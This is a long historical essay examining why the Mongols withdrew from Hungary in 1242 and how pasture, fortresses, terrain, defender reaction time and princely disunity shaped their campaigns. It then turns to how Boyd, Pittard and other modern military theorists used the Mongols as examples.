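Büntgen and Di Cosmo think the thaw then turned much of the low ground to marsh. Horses already thin from the winter would have had less to eat, and it would have been harder to move riders and siege engines. They cite two failed attacks. Roger writes that the Mongols could not take Székesfehérvár, which stood among marshes, because the snow and ice were about to melt. Deep mud kept Qadan from the walls of Trogir, on the Adriatic.

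The tree rings are weak evidence for what happened in March because they mainly reflect the summer of 1242, after the Mongols had gone. The maps of summer drought are also based on tree rings and have a similar problem, although summer soil moisture depends partly on earlier rain and snow. The maps also place the exceptional wetness of 1242 in north-western Hungary and the countries beyond it, while most of the Great Plain lies farther south and east. The case for March therefore depends on a few sentences in the chronicles.

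*Climate of doubt* (Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues, 2017) argues that a wet spring would have helped the Mongols. Hungary's farmers and herders usually suffered from drought, and spring floods made the grass grow better. From 1921 to 2010, four major crops did better in years with more rain between March and August. The Cumans, also nomads, later settled on the plain's river flats, and Batu chose to live near the marshes of the lower Volga. A few years after the invasion, King Béla warned the pope that the Mongols could settle their families and animals in Hungary "marvellously well".

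They also explain the two failed attacks differently. Marshes protected Székesfehérvár in any year, and Trogir stood on an island behind a sea channel. They blame the famine that followed the invasion on the Mongols, who had kept farmers from their fields for two growing seasons and taken their draught animals.

Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2017), in *Reply to ‘Climate of doubt’*, answer that Béla's political letter described normal conditions, not those of spring 1242. They say modern harvests are a poor guide because engineers have drained much of the plain since the eighteenth century. In the thirteenth century water levels were rising, and villages had been moving to higher ground. They add that western Hungary escaped most of the destruction because the Mongols reached it only in 1242, when the weather was hindering them.

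Büntgen and Di Cosmo are right about the modern harvests. They can also answer the objection that buried coins and burned villages are concentrated on the plain, since the Mongols had all of 1241 to do that damage. But even if the ground was too wet in March, more grass would have followed within weeks, so Batu had reason to wait rather than leave. The Mongols also left with loaded wagons, which would have been very difficult in mud bad enough to cripple their cavalry. The cold had helped them more than anything else that winter, by freezing the river that had held them up for ten months.

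### Fortresses, losses and smaller aims

In *Deep ditches and well-built walls*, Pow (2012) argued that the Mongols could not overcome Europe's fortifications in the 1240s with the men and siege engines they had. In Hungary, stone walls held out better than wood and earth, but a fortification's location may have mattered even more. The citadel of Esztergom and the abbey of Pannonhalma, both on hills, survived. On the plain, people from seventy villages gathered behind a moat at Pereg and held out for a week before the Mongols filled in the moat and captured Pereg.

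Some fortresses survived behind the Mongol lines. Yurasov (2026), in *Changing Objectives of Batu’s Campaign in Hungary*, uses a letter to the pope dated 2 February 1242 to identify five that were still holding out in land the Mongols had overrun the previous spring. All five, including Pozsony (now Bratislava) and Nitra, were in the north of the kingdom.

These fortresses help explain why the Mongols did not finish conquering Hungary, but not why they also gave up the plain, where few strongholds remained and they had already set up a government. Roger, their prisoner, describes about a hundred officials who kept order, administered justice and collected gifts. He says his own overseer governed nearly a thousand villages. That government is also the best evidence against the idea that Batu came only to raid Hungary or punish it for sheltering the Cumans.

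Yurasov thinks Batu's aims shrank as the campaign went on. In 1241 he meant to annex Hungary, so the Mongols needed officials and let some peasants bring in the harvest. By early 1242 annexation no longer looked possible, so they tried to loot the royal and church treasures at Székesfehérvár and Esztergom. Finally they tried to catch Béla and make him pay tribute, but he escaped to the Adriatic islands. Yurasov thinks the Mongols left mainly because their army was wearing out and could not replace its men, and that Ögedei's death gave Batu a convenient excuse.

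The excuse depends on the news having arrived in time, which is doubtful, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that. Yurasov has more difficulty explaining why the Mongols stopped at the Danube in April 1241. He calls it a clear strategic mistake that gave the Hungarians time to recover, and finds no explanation in the sources. Laszlovszky and colleagues argue that Hungarian troops were defending the crossings. Roger describes men breaking the ice and fighting on it every day. The Mongols had crossed bigger rivers before, and riders could ford the Danube in a dry summer, so the water alone is unlikely to have stopped them.

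Evidence for heavy Mongol losses is weaker. Carpini reports that many Mongols died in Poland and Hungary, but he wanted Christian rulers to believe they could win. Subutai's biography, which says Batu wanted to retreat from Mohi, is better evidence because it comes from the Mongol side. Even so, the army was strong enough to attack Bulgaria on its way home.

In a 2025 book, Pow adds other causes to his earlier explanation, which relied on fortifications alone. He thinks the Mongols considered their losses after six years of campaigning and the sieges still ahead, and decided that Europe would need a larger army raised for the purpose. In his account, they meant to come back, but the deaths of Güyük and Möngke and the break-up of the empire prevented it. This explanation fits the evidence better than any single cause, though having so many parts also makes it harder to disprove.

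### How a siege kept the herds in one place

Fortresses were partly a pasture problem, because a besieging army had to send its horses farther and farther out for grass. The table shows how far, assuming the same pasture yield as before, 15 lb (6.8 kg) of grass per pony per day, full-strength tümens with five ponies per man, and no new growth.

| Length of siege | Distance grazed around the camp, one tümen | Distance grazed around the camp, five tümens |
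|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.6 miles (7.4 km) | 10 miles (16 km) |
| 60 days | 6.5 miles (10 km) | 14.5 miles (23 km) |
| 180 days | 11 miles (18 km) | 25 miles (40 km) |

By the end of a two-month siege, five tümens would be grazing some of their ponies a day's march from camp. The herders could not bring them in quickly if a relief army appeared, and guarding them would take men away from the siege. Marsh, forest or hills around the castle would force the herds to graze even farther away. The Mongols could keep up a blockade for years, as they did at Girdkuh in Iran, but only with a small force or with food from elsewhere.

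A defender with several strong castles could therefore slow a Mongol army down without beating it. If the Mongols besieged each castle, they would advance no faster than infantry. If they rode past, the garrisons could attack their foragers and supply parties. In Hungary they mostly bypassed the strongest castles, so they kept moving but did not complete the conquest.

### Syria and the battle of Ain Jalut

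Hülegü explained the 1260 withdrawal from Syria in a 1262 letter to Louis IX, whereas historians have no explanation from the commander for the withdrawal from Hungary. He wrote that he had sent troops to the mountains of Greater Armenia because his army usually moved to cool mountains in summer and because it had used up most of the grass and food in Syria.

Hülegü had a motive to make the withdrawal sound routine, because he was looking for an ally and the Mamluks had beaten the men he left behind. Pow cites the Armenian historian Vardan in support of the letter, but Vardan only confirms that Hülegü usually wintered in Mughan, which does not explain why he left Syria in spring.

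Smith's figures for the pasture along the river Orontes make the letter more believable. If Hülegü brought 100,000 men with five ponies each, and each pony ate 15 lb of grass a day, the ponies would have eaten all 1,600 square miles (4,100 km²) of pasture in about 73 days. Hülegü took Aleppo in January, so the grass would have run out around early April. The size of the army is a guess, and the troops could have spread out beyond the Orontes while no enemy was near. Still, an army that large could hardly have stayed together through a Syrian summer.

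In 1244 the Mongol general Yasa'ur rode into Syria, demanded that its rulers submit, and left without besieging anything. Two writers from the region report that the summer heat had damaged his horses' hooves.

The same pasture could have fed about 100,000 ponies all year, enough for 20,000 men. Hülegü left his general Kitbuqa with a force of roughly that size or smaller, and the Mamluks destroyed it at Ain Jalut in September 1260. Smith and Morgan think shortages of grass and water limited the size of the army the Mongols could keep in Syria. The Mamluks had bigger, fodder-fed horses. As Smith points out in *«Тахиййат»*, farming countries could raise such horses on fewer acres, and the horses could carry armoured men. They needed supply trains, but this was less of a handicap for an army defending land close to its stores.

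Reuven Amitai-Preiss doubts that pasture was so decisive, since an invader could also use Syria's granaries and fields. The Mongols evidently did not think Syria was beyond them, because they invaded again in 1281, 1299, 1300 and 1303. A lack of pasture can explain why Kitbuqa's army was small and had no large force nearby to help it, but not why he lost to an army that may not have been much bigger than his own.

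The Mamluks made the shortage worse by burning grassland on the Mongols' likely routes. Grass burns best when it is dry, in late summer and autumn, just before the Mongols usually set out. An army marching 15 miles (24 km) a day would take four days to cross a burned belt 60 miles (97 km) wide. The ponies could live off their fat for that long, but they would reach Syria thinner and have nothing to eat if they had to go back the same way. The Mamluks lost little by burning the grass, although local herders lost their pasture too.

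### Heat, rivers and rice fields

The Mongols met worse heat farther south. After Jalal al-Din escaped across the Indus in 1221, Chinggis sent a detachment after him into India. According to Juvaini, it was about to take the city of Multan when the heat forced it to leave. Later Mongol armies usually invaded India in winter and went home before the hot season.

In Vietnam, Mongol armies captured the capital, now Hanoi, more than once but never held it for long. Heat, disease and Vietnamese attacks drove them out in 1285. They returned in 1287 with a supply fleet, but the Vietnamese sank or captured many of the ships, and the army had to retreat the next spring for lack of food. Flooded rice fields were hard to ride through and had little grass, so an army there depended on grain, which the defenders could hide or burn.

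Southern China had similar country and many more fortified cities. In 1259 Möngke kept up a siege in Sichuan through the summer instead of resting his army somewhere cooler. Disease spread through his camp and he died in August, although the sources disagree about the cause. The Mongols conquered the Song only after Khubilai had built a river fleet and a large force of Chinese infantry.

Jack Wilson, reviewing Pow's book, applies this to Hungary. He argues that if the Mongols had failed at the Yangtze, historians would now say that no army of mounted archers could have crossed it. With more time and a different kind of army, the Mongols might have overcome an obstacle that had once stopped them. But the Song war lasted more than forty years, so they overcame the terrain there largely by giving up their usual speed.

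The best counterexample is the march of Subutai's son Uriyangkhadai. In 1259 he set out from the south-west to meet the other Mongol armies on the Yangtze. He marched about 500 miles (800 km) through hills, forest and rice country, by way of Guilin, and reached Changsha around the end of the year. Early in 1260 he crossed the Yangtze and joined Khubilai's forces.

But his army was unusual. The *Yuan Shi* gives him 3,000 horsemen and 10,000 local troops. With five ponies each, the horsemen would have needed 15,000 animals, less than a third of a full tümen's herd. Much of the army also knew the climate and could fight on foot. He travelled in the cooler months and did not stay for long sieges; he besieged Changsha but left without taking it. So a small mixed force could cross southern China fairly quickly, but it could not conquer it on the way.

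### Hungary's castles and the invasion of 1285–1286

After 1242 Béla encouraged his nobles to build castles on good sites. Laszlovszky and colleagues report that the historian Erik Fügedi counted between 147 and 172 new ones by 1300. The king also moved the people of Pest across the Danube to the hill of Buda, and by 1246 he had persuaded many Cumans to return. Ordinary people supplied the taxes and labour for the castles, and some complained.

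Most of the new castles stood near the western and northern borders, facing Austria and Bohemia, rather than on the plains that the Mongols had devastated. Laszlovszky and colleagues give two reasons: the west had suffered less and could better afford to build, and it had more hills. Many nobles probably also wanted castles for their quarrels with neighbours and with the king. The invasion showed which sites were easiest to defend, but fear of the Mongols was only one reason for building on them.

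Nogai and Töle Buqa of the Golden Horde led the Mongols back into Hungary in the winter of 1285. The Hungarians resisted much more effectively this time, and the invaders suffered from disease, bad weather and hunger during a disorderly retreat. Rashid al-Din nevertheless claims that Nogai conquered Hungary.

Castles probably contributed to the failure of the 1285 invasion by protecting people and food, but historians cannot separate their effect from that of the weather. Historians are also unsure how large the invasion was. Writers who described it mentioned storms and starvation among the Mongols, while those who described Batu's withdrawal in 1242 mentioned neither, which weakens the climate explanation for that withdrawal.

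Töle Buqa took more care of his horses in his next campaign. Before he invaded Poland in 1287, he left the weak ones to graze near Volodymyr, in the neighbouring Rus principality of Volhynia.

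## When speed beat the defender's reaction time, and when it did not

An attacking army arrives before the defenders are in place if:

distance ÷ march rate < days to detect + days to report + days to decide + days to muster

The right-hand side is the defender's reaction time, counted from the day the army sets out.

An army marching 16 miles (26 km) a day, Smith's standard for the Mongols, reaches a target 300 miles (480 km) away in about 19 days. An army marching 12 miles (19 km) a day takes 25. If the defenders spot the army after one day, a rider takes six days to bring the news, the ruler takes three to decide and the troops take 12 to gather, the total reaction time is 22 days. The faster army arrives three days before the defenders are ready, and the slower one arrives three days after.

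The extra speed matters only because the defender needs 22 days to prepare, and the faster army arrives in 19 days while the slower one takes 25. A defender who needed 15 days would be ready for both armies, and one who needed 40 would be ready for neither. The faster army arrives about six days sooner over 300 miles, but only two days sooner over 100 miles (160 km), so a third more speed seldom changes whether a defender near the frontier is ready in time.

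Surprise, the season and false alarms can change it too. The table uses a fixed distance of 300 miles and an assumed pace of 50 miles (80 km) a day for the rider.

| Case | Army's days | Defender's days | First in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 miles a day | 19 | 22 | Army |
| 12 miles a day | 25 | 22 | Defender |
| 12 miles a day, unseen for the first 100 miles | 25 | 27 | Army |
| 12 miles a day, snow delays the muster by five days | 25 | 27 | Army |
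| 12 miles a day, after a false alarm the ruler waits six more days for a second report | 25 | 28 | Army |
| 16 miles a day, troops already gathered | 19 | 10 | Defender |

The model covers only who arrives first, not who wins. Béla had an army in the field at Mohi and still lost, and a late defender may be safe behind good walls.

### The Rus principalities, 1237–1238

Batu's army took more than a year to approach the Rus lands. It subdued the Volga Bulgars in 1236 and invaded the Kipchak country in spring 1237, according to *Mongol Invasion of Poland in the Thirteenth Century*. Yuri, the grand prince of Vladimir, knew a good deal about Mongol intentions. He had captured Mongol envoys to Hungary, and he gave Friar Julian a warning for King Béla. Julian left in the autumn and saw that the region was already preparing for war.

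Ryazan stood on the river Oka, Kolomna and Moscow on the Moskva, and Vladimir on the Klyazma. In summer these rivers were obstacles in a land of forest and bog. The Mongols waited for them to freeze and could then use them as level roads between the cities.

IntraText's *Novgorod Chronicle* reports that the Mongols sent a sorceress and two men to Ryazan to demand a tenth of everything, including people and horses. The princes there refused and asked Yuri for help. He neither came nor sent help, because he wanted to "make war separately". The Mongols advanced on Ryazan on 16 December 1237, built a stockade around it, and took it on the 21st.

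Yuri could hardly have saved Ryazan by then. On the model's figures, he needed two or three days to get the message, three to decide, 12 to gather his men and ten to march the roughly 120 miles (190 km) from Vladimir, about 27 days in all. Help could have arrived in time only if he had started in late November. The chronicler does not date the request, so Yuri may have received it early enough to help and refused.

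He had much more time to defend Vladimir. The Mongols reached it on 3 February 1238, 49 days after they advanced on Ryazan, and he needed only about 18 days to hear the news, decide and muster. He did send troops to Kolomna, where they joined Prince Roman of Ryazan and lost a hard battle around the new year. Vladimir Rudakov (2023) notes in *The Memory of the Two Battles of the Batu's Invasion Epoch* that Chinggis's son Kulkan died of a wound he received there. Kulkan was almost the only prince of the family to die in the western campaign.

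The table shows how fast the Mongols moved, using straight lines between the main places.

| Who was moving | Dates | Miles (km) | Miles (km) a day, with halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, Ryazan to Vladimir by way of Kolomna and Moscow | 21 December – 3 February | 255 (410) | 5.8 (9) |
| Part of the army, Vladimir to Torzhok | 7–21 February | 215 (350) | 15 (25) |
| Burundai's force, Vladimir to the river Sit | 7 February – 4 March | 165 (265) | 6.6 (11) |

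World History Encyclopedia dates the fall of Vladimir to 7 February, four days after the Mongols arrived. Yuri had already left. In a chronicle edited in Vladimir, he camped on the Sit, a small river in the far north-west of his lands, to gather an army and wait for his brothers. In the Novgorod version, he fled and began to gather an army only when the Mongols were close behind. He sent out 3,000 scouts, whose commander ran back to report that the enemy had surrounded them. A third chronicler writes that Yuri had posted no sentries and that the Mongol general Burundai surprised him. Yuri died on 4 March.

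Rudakov believes the story that Yuri fled, because the country around the Sit had no fortresses, fodder or recruits and was a better place to hide than to raise an army. Whatever Yuri intended, he had been away from his capital for about a month and was still not ready to fight. Burundai had 25 days to cover a distance that would have taken 11 at an ordinary march rate, so poor scouting explains the surprise better than Mongol speed does.

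The advance to Torzhok, a town on the road to Novgorod, was much faster. The Mongols averaged 15 miles a day for two weeks while they or other detachments captured towns along the way. Some of them may have set out before Vladimir fell, which would lower the average. Torzhok held out for about two weeks, and Novgorod sent no help. Novgorod is about 170 miles (270 km) away, so on the same assumptions a relief force would have needed about a month from the start of the siege. The Mongols beat Novgorod's reaction time in that narrow sense, but Ryazan had fallen two months earlier, and the people of Novgorod could have mustered then.

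After taking Torzhok, the Mongols rode to within about 66 miles (106 km) of Novgorod and turned back. The chronicler thanks God and the saints, while historians often credit the coming thaw. The thaw explanation is stronger if Torzhok fell on 23 March, the date World History Encyclopedia gives, because the ice would soon have become unsafe. But the chronicler gives 5 March, which fits a two-week siege better. The confusion may come from his own text, because he also calls it the day of St Nikon, whose usual feast is 23 March.

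The Mongols' speed may have mattered more for finishing the campaign before the spring thaw than for outpacing the princes. They took 62 days to get from Ryazan to Torzhok. If they had taken 50% longer, they would have arrived in late March, just before the thaw, with a siege still ahead of them.

The princes fought separately or not at all. Ryazan fell without help, its surviving troops were lost at Kolomna with a detachment from Vladimir, and Yuri was absent when his capital fell. Rudakov counted 37 princes named in the early chronicles' accounts of the invasion years. Thirteen died, 18 fled or probably fled, five were at a safe distance, and the Mongols may have captured one. With so few princes still in the field, even a town that held out for a long time could not expect relief. Gateway to Russia's *How the Mongols subjugated Russia* says the small town of Kozelsk held out for more than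 50 days that spring. That would have been ample time for a relief army to arrive if there had been one.

### The Jin and Song wars

The Mongols broke organised resistance in north-eastern Rus in one winter. Much the same horsemen took from 1211 to 1234 to defeat the Jin, and their main war against the Song ran from 1235 to 1279.

The war with the Jin began with a success that fits the model well. The Jin had spread their troops along a line of frontier walls. The Ongut, who helped guard that frontier, had already allied themselves with Chinggis, which weakened the defenders' ability to detect an attack. In August 1211 the Mongols attacked the centre of the Jin army in the mountains north-west of Zhongdu, and the troops on either side did not come to its aid in time. Modern estimates put the Jin army at under 50,000, compared with the traditional figure of 400,000.

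The battlefield was only about 120 miles from Zhongdu, the Jin capital, or eight days' march at 15 miles (24 km) a day, but Zhongdu did not surrender until May 1215. By then the court had moved to Kaifeng, south of the Yellow River. An army could have marched from Zhongdu to Kaifeng in about 25 days, but Kaifeng held out until 1233, 18 years after Zhongdu surrendered.

The Jin could replace a lost army, but the Rus princes could not do so within a winter. For example, a state that has 60,000 soldiers and loses 30,000 a year runs out in four years if it recruits 15,000 a year, and in 12 years if it recruits 25,000. Recruitment depends on how much land the state still holds to tax and draw soldiers from, and on whether the invader can take that land. The time the invader takes to reach the frontier does not affect this calculation.

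Mobility helped the Mongols finish the war against the Jin. In 1231 Tolui led an army through Song territory to get behind the Yellow River defences. The route was long and slow, but it brought him in where the defences were weak. The Jin pulled troops away from the river to face him, Ögedei crossed it, and the Mongols destroyed the last large Jin field army early in 1232.

The Song had more territory to retreat into, a large population and a navy. Their twin cities of Xiangyang and Fancheng stood on opposite banks of the Han, which flows into the Yangtze. Hanson (2004), in *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch’eng and the Song military*, identifies the Mongol commander there as Aju, whose father Uriyangkhadai and grandfather Subutai were also generals. The siege took him almost five years.

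Reaction time had little to do with the result at Xiangyang. The Song court had years to send help and did send fleets up the river, but the besiegers had built forts along the banks and a fleet of their own. Xiangyang surrendered early in 1273, a month after Fancheng fell. The Song capital, Hangzhou, was about 490 miles (790 km) to the east, or 33 days away at 15 miles a day, but it did not surrender until February 1276, almost three years later.

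Armstrong, a US Navy helicopter pilot who wrote about the campaign for HistoryNet, thinks Khubilai's navy gave him the decisive edge. Once the river forts had fallen and the Song fleets had been destroyed, the Mongols could march and sail down the Yangtze. *The naval power of the Yuan dynasty* (Nakajima, 2017) retraces the conquest and also compares the two sides' fleets. The war ended at sea on 19 March 1279, in a battle that *Song Dynasty falls as Mongols complete conquest of China* (Oxford University Press) describes as a victory of the Mongol fleet over the Song fleet.

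Defections as well as a navy helped Khubilai conquer the Song. Lü Wenhuan, the general who surrendered Xiangyang, belonged to a family that commanded much of the Song frontier, and his relatives also went over to the Mongols. Khubilai would otherwise have had to besiege them one by one.

The lengths of these wars exaggerate the difference from Rus, because other wars drew Mongol forces away. Chinggis took most of his army west in 1219 and left the Jin to a smaller force. Khubilai spent the early 1260s fighting his brother Ariq Böke. But even the final Song campaign, backed by the empire's richest ruler, took 11 years from the start of the siege of Xiangyang.

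### Speed against the other causes

The Mongols beat enemies who were just as fast. The Kipchaks also rode steppe ponies, led spare horses and shot composite bows. Any Mongol advantage over them had to come from something other than speed, such as discipline, numbers, better command or the trick that separated the Kipchaks from the Alans. Mongol armies also won when they moved slowly. Hülegü's army averaged four miles (6 km) a day and took Maymun Diz and Baghdad.

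Given these comparisons, fast marching was probably not the main cause of the conquests, although it could still decide an episode when the defenders were close to the threshold.

Division among the princes is a stronger explanation for 1237–38, though it is not entirely separate from speed. Princes who have to persuade one another take longer to decide and muster, so even a moderately fast army can beat them. Siege skill also reduced the time defenders had to respond. Ryazan fell in five days, which left almost no time for relief, however fast the army had travelled there.

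The Mongols made those sieges quicker by using captives. According to Friar Julian, they first devastated the countryside, then forced the inhabitants to storm their own fortress and killed any who retreated. He heard this secondhand, including from refugees with good reason to fear the Mongols, but other writers describe the same practice. In China the Mongols used conquered people on a far larger scale, as infantry, engineers and sailors.

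The effect of terror is harder to measure. Terror may have helped persuade so many Rus princes to flee, although a prince with few troops had good reason to flee anyway. It did not make the towns surrender. The Novgorod chronicler says the men of Moscow ran away "having seen nothing", but Torzhok fought for two weeks after hearing what had happened elsewhere, and Kozelsk fought for seven weeks.

Evidence about individual towns could distinguish between these causes better than the lengths of whole wars. If marching speed was decisive, the towns with the least warning should have fallen most easily. If walls and siege skill mattered more, towns with similar defences should have held out for similar lengths of time, however much warning they had. If terror was the main cause, later towns should have surrendered sooner than earlier ones.

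The four sieges of 1237–38 are too few for a proper test, but they don't suggest that terror made later towns fall sooner. Ryazan lasted five days, Vladimir four, Torzhok about two weeks and Kozelsk more than seven weeks, so the later towns mostly held out longer. Longer warning doesn't explain this well either, because Vladimir had seven weeks' notice and fell faster than Ryazan. Kozelsk had the most warning, but it also faced a tired army during the spring thaw.

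A better test would need the dates when each ruler heard of an attack, called up troops and had them in place. The Rus chroniclers usually recorded only the day a town fell. Song officials dated their orders and reports, so the attempts to relieve Xiangyang are probably a better case to study.

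## The Mongols in modern theories of tempo and manoeuvre

Most soldiers who have written about the Mongols rate speed more highly than the campaign record justifies. They usually came to the subject with a problem in their own army already in mind, and took from the campaigns what helped with that problem.

### Russian officers and the steppe

After a Russian expedition against the Central Asian khanate of Khiva failed in 1839, General Mikhail Ivanin studied how earlier armies had coped in the same region. In 1875 he wrote an account of the campaigns of Chinggis Khan and the later conqueror Tamerlane. According to Hernandez Perez (2022), in *Comparing Russian and American Military Studies*, Ivanin wanted officers to stop believing that the Mongols had won by numbers or ferocity. He advised that an army on the steppe should travel like a migrating people, with its food and water close at hand.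 He also wanted a journal on Asian warfare, and lessons on these campaigns at the military academy.

Ivanin was thus more interested in supply than in speed. In 1879 Russian troops attacked the Turkmen fortress of Geok Tepe, ran short of food and water, and retreated after losing almost half their baggage animals. They took it in 1881, after setting up a supply base much closer. Hernandez Perez sees Ivanin's ideas in the second attempt, but the shortages of 1879 were reason enough for the officers to improve their supply.

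Later Russian teachers gave the Mongols a small place in the syllabus. General Mikhnevich gave them a short section in an 1896 textbook, with a map of the battle of Mohi. Alexander Svechin, who taught at both the imperial and the Soviet academies, treated them as an exception to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's rule that an attacker grows weaker as he advances. Svechin thought a nomad army could grow stronger because it picked up men and supplies on the way, though he suspected that the Mongols' advance had eventually weakened them in Hungary.

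The émigré historian Khara-Davan was far more enthusiastic. In 1929 he ranked Chinggis, Jebe and Subutai above Caesar and Napoleon because they had suffered no great defeats. He overlooked the Volga Bulgars' defeat of Jebe and Subutai's army in 1223.

Some writers go further and trace Soviet "deep operations" to the Mongols. Under this 1930s doctrine, an army would break through a front and send tanks, aircraft and airborne troops far behind it, so that the defender had to fight everywhere at once. Chris Bellamy argued in a 1983 article, "Heirs of Genghis Khan", that the Mongols influenced the imperial Russian and Soviet armies. Fournier (2013), in *Boyd and the Past*, counts Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the doctrine's best-known advocate, among the followers of Mongol methods, but gives no source.

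The evidence for this is circumstantial. Soviet officers could have read about the Mongols at the academy, and the methods look alike. But Svechin, who did write about the Mongols, was Tukhachevsky's opponent in the strategic debates of the 1920s, and the planners had much more recent examples in the First World War and the Russian Civil War. *The Mongolian Imperial Idea in the Works of Russian Historians before 1991* (Drobyshev, 2026) finds that Soviet scholars pushed the Mongol Empire to the margins and played down the role of Chinggis, but it concerns civilian historians and so doesn't show what soldiers read. A Soviet planner's statement that he had taken the idea from the Mongols would be much better evidence than the resemblance.

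### Liddell Hart and the American staff colleges

Pittard's *Thirteenth Century Mongol Warfare* (1994) dates wide military interest in the Mongols to Basil Liddell Hart's *Great Captains Unveiled* (1927). Ivanin had written about them half a century earlier, but few people outside Russia had read him. Liddell Hart was campaigning for a small, fast, mechanised British army, and Fournier notes that he likened Mongol warriors to modern fighter aircraft. The comparison overstated the Mongols' speed, since their armies averaged about 15 miles (24 km) a day on their faster campaigns.

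American officers took an interest in the Mongols in the 1980s, when the US Army expected to fight a larger Soviet force in Europe. The Mongols were an attractive precedent because they had beaten larger enemies by manoeuvre. The Army's new doctrine, AirLand Battle, had four principles: initiative, agility, depth and synchronization. In *The Mongol Warrior Epic*, McCreight (1983) argued that the Mongols had anticipated modern manoeuvre doctrine by more than 700 years. *Genghis Khan's Seizing of Battle Initiative Via Flexible Deployment* (2018) describes a 1986 article in which Dana Pittard compared Mongol methods with AirLand Battle.

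Pittard's 1994 study is more ambitious. His teachers at Fort Leavenworth disagreed about who had invented operational art, the skill of linking many battles and movements into one campaign. One credited Ulysses Grant in 1864–65 and another credited Napoleon in his 1809 campaign, but both thought earlier generals had mostly moved a single mass of men towards a single battle. Pittard took five criteria from the US Army's field manual: strategic goals, the military conditions for reaching them, sequential and simultaneous operations, allocation of resources, and commanders with broad vision. He found all five in the Mongol invasions of Khwarazm and central Europe.

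His case is good on the central point, since forces that left Otrar by separate roads, or entered Poland and Hungary within a few weeks of each other, were not a single mass. He also saw that pasture limited how long a Mongol army could stay in one place, which many admirers of the Mongols forget. But his criteria are loose enough to fit almost any well-planned invasion, and some of his facts are doubtful. He gives the shah nearly 400,000 men against 120,000 to 150,000 Mongols, while Sverdrup gives the shah about 40,000 against at least 75,000. He also says Batu's entire centre column covered more than 186 miles (300 km) in four days to reach the Danube, but only a detachment could have moved that fast.

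Pittard sometimes infers a plan from how events turned out. He treats Jebe and Subutai's ride around the Caspian as a reconnaissance that Chinggis ordered to follow up his success, although it began as a manhunt. *Reconstructing Mongol Intent* (2026), an article on that expedition, warns against such inferences because no statement of the Mongols' own purpose survives.

According to Hernandez Perez, Pittard told his school to teach the Mongols or rename itself the School of Advanced Euro-American Military Studies. The school did neither, and in 2005 an official textbook on operational art again left out the Mongols.

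### Boyd's cycle

The most influential American to use the Mongols as an example was John Boyd, a fighter pilot who retired from the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975. He published very little and spread his ideas through briefings that could last 15 hours. The slides are now in print in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). The longest set, "Patterns of Conflict", begins with air combat, including the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots did well against the Soviet-built MiG-15. Boyd thought the ability to switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another mattered more than top speed. He then looked for the same advantage in the rest of military history.

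Boyd divided what a pilot or an army does into observation, orientation, decision and action, a cycle usually called the OODA loop. Observation takes in outside events and the results of one's last action. Orientation turns those observations into a picture of what is going on. It draws on new information, past experience, culture and inherited traits, and on the ability to take old ideas apart and recombine them. A decision is a hypothesis about what will work, and action tests it.

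Boyd's own drawing of the loop, from 1995, has two arrows from orientation that most diagrams leave out. One goes back to observation, because what people expect affects what they notice. The other goes straight to action and skips the decision, as when an experienced driver brakes without thinking. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an account by one of his associates, Boyd was still describing a plain sequence of four steps in 1989. The Mongol slides date from 1987 at the latest, so he wrote them before he drew the fuller version.

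Orientation matters more than speed because someone who misunderstands the situation will only make mistakes sooner by acting faster. The watchman at Nur in 1220 saw Chinggis's advance party in good time but took the riders for merchants. He needed to consider that a Mongol army might have crossed the desert, and neither sharper eyes nor a faster horse would have helped him do that.

Getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation before his response to the previous situation can take effect. If the defender needs *d* days to complete all four steps and the attacker makes a new move every *a* days, the response comes roughly *d/a* moves late. If *d* is 12 and *a* is six, the defender is two moves behind. The attacker can double that by moving every three days, or by confusing the defender so that he takes 24 days. Boyd wanted to do both, to "compress own time and stretch-out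 adversary time".

He hoped to disorient the defender, who would keep acting on situations that no longer existed while his reports contradicted one another. The defender would overreact to some threats and ignore others until his army stopped working as a whole. That collapse doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because a commander who is two moves behind can still hold out if he has strong walls, fresh reserves or a plan that doesn't depend on the enemy's latest move.

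### Boyd on the Mongols

Boyd credited the Mongols with better mobility, communications, intelligence and leadership than their enemies. After showing a map of the invasion of Khwarazm, he asked why the outnumbered and widely scattered Mongol armies did not lose their columns one at a time. He answered that they combined these advantages with propaganda and terror, and so operated inside their enemies' decision loops.

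The campaign suggests a simpler answer, which is that the shah had no field army with which to attack the separate columns. When Jalal al-Din gathered one in 1221, he beat two Mongol forces separately. On Sverdrup's figures, the Mongols were not outnumbered. Slow reactions also don't explain why the shah never relieved Otrar.

Boyd's idea works better for the battle of the Kalka in 1223. The Mongols had no great advantage in speed there, but the Rus princes thought the retreating Mongols were fleeing. They misjudged the enemy whether or not Jebe and Subutai had planned the retreat as a trap.

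Terror is the weakest part of his explanation. He thought it drained the will to resist and caused collapse, but Torzhok and Kozelsk held out longer than the Rus cities the Mongols had already destroyed.

### The Marine Corps manual

Boyd lectured to young U.S. Marine Corps officers at Quantico, Virginia, and his editor Grant Hammond gives him much of the credit for the Corps's adoption of manoeuvre warfare. The Corps's official statement of that doctrine is *Warfighting* (MCDP 1, 1997), which revised a 1989 manual and is still current. *Warfighting* aims to shatter the enemy's cohesion with rapid, focused and unexpected actions. It treats tempo as a way to gain an advantage in time, as a flank attack gains one in space. These advantages can make an inferior force stronger than the enemy at the place and moment that matter.

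This is close to Boyd's view, since tempo matters only relative to the enemy's. The Army manual that Pittard used defined tempo as the rate of military action, which a commander might raise or lower to keep the initiative. By that definition, an army can have a high tempo and still be slower than its opponent.

The Marines also count time spent on things other than marching. *MCDP 1-3*, their manual on tactics, gives the example of a repair team that takes two days to fix a vehicle when another could do it overnight. It also encourages marines to feel guilty when they are idle. But an army that depended on grass could not always hurry, and Hülegü spent a whole summer near Almalyk fattening his ponies.

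In 2012 Benfield, a Marine lieutenant colonel, compared the invasion of Khwarazm with the doctrine in *Warfighting*, the Marine Corps manual, and found a good match. This is unsurprising, because the manual draws substantially on the ideas of Boyd, who had used the same invasion as an example.

Boyd and the Army also used the Mongols for different purposes. Pittard admired how closely they synchronized their columns. Boyd liked separate forces to work in harmony, but he worried about synchronization as a principle. Synchronization can slow an army, as it did in the advance on Maymun Diz in 1256, when Hülegü's column took over three weeks longer than it needed.

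### "Cyberwar Is Coming!" and swarming

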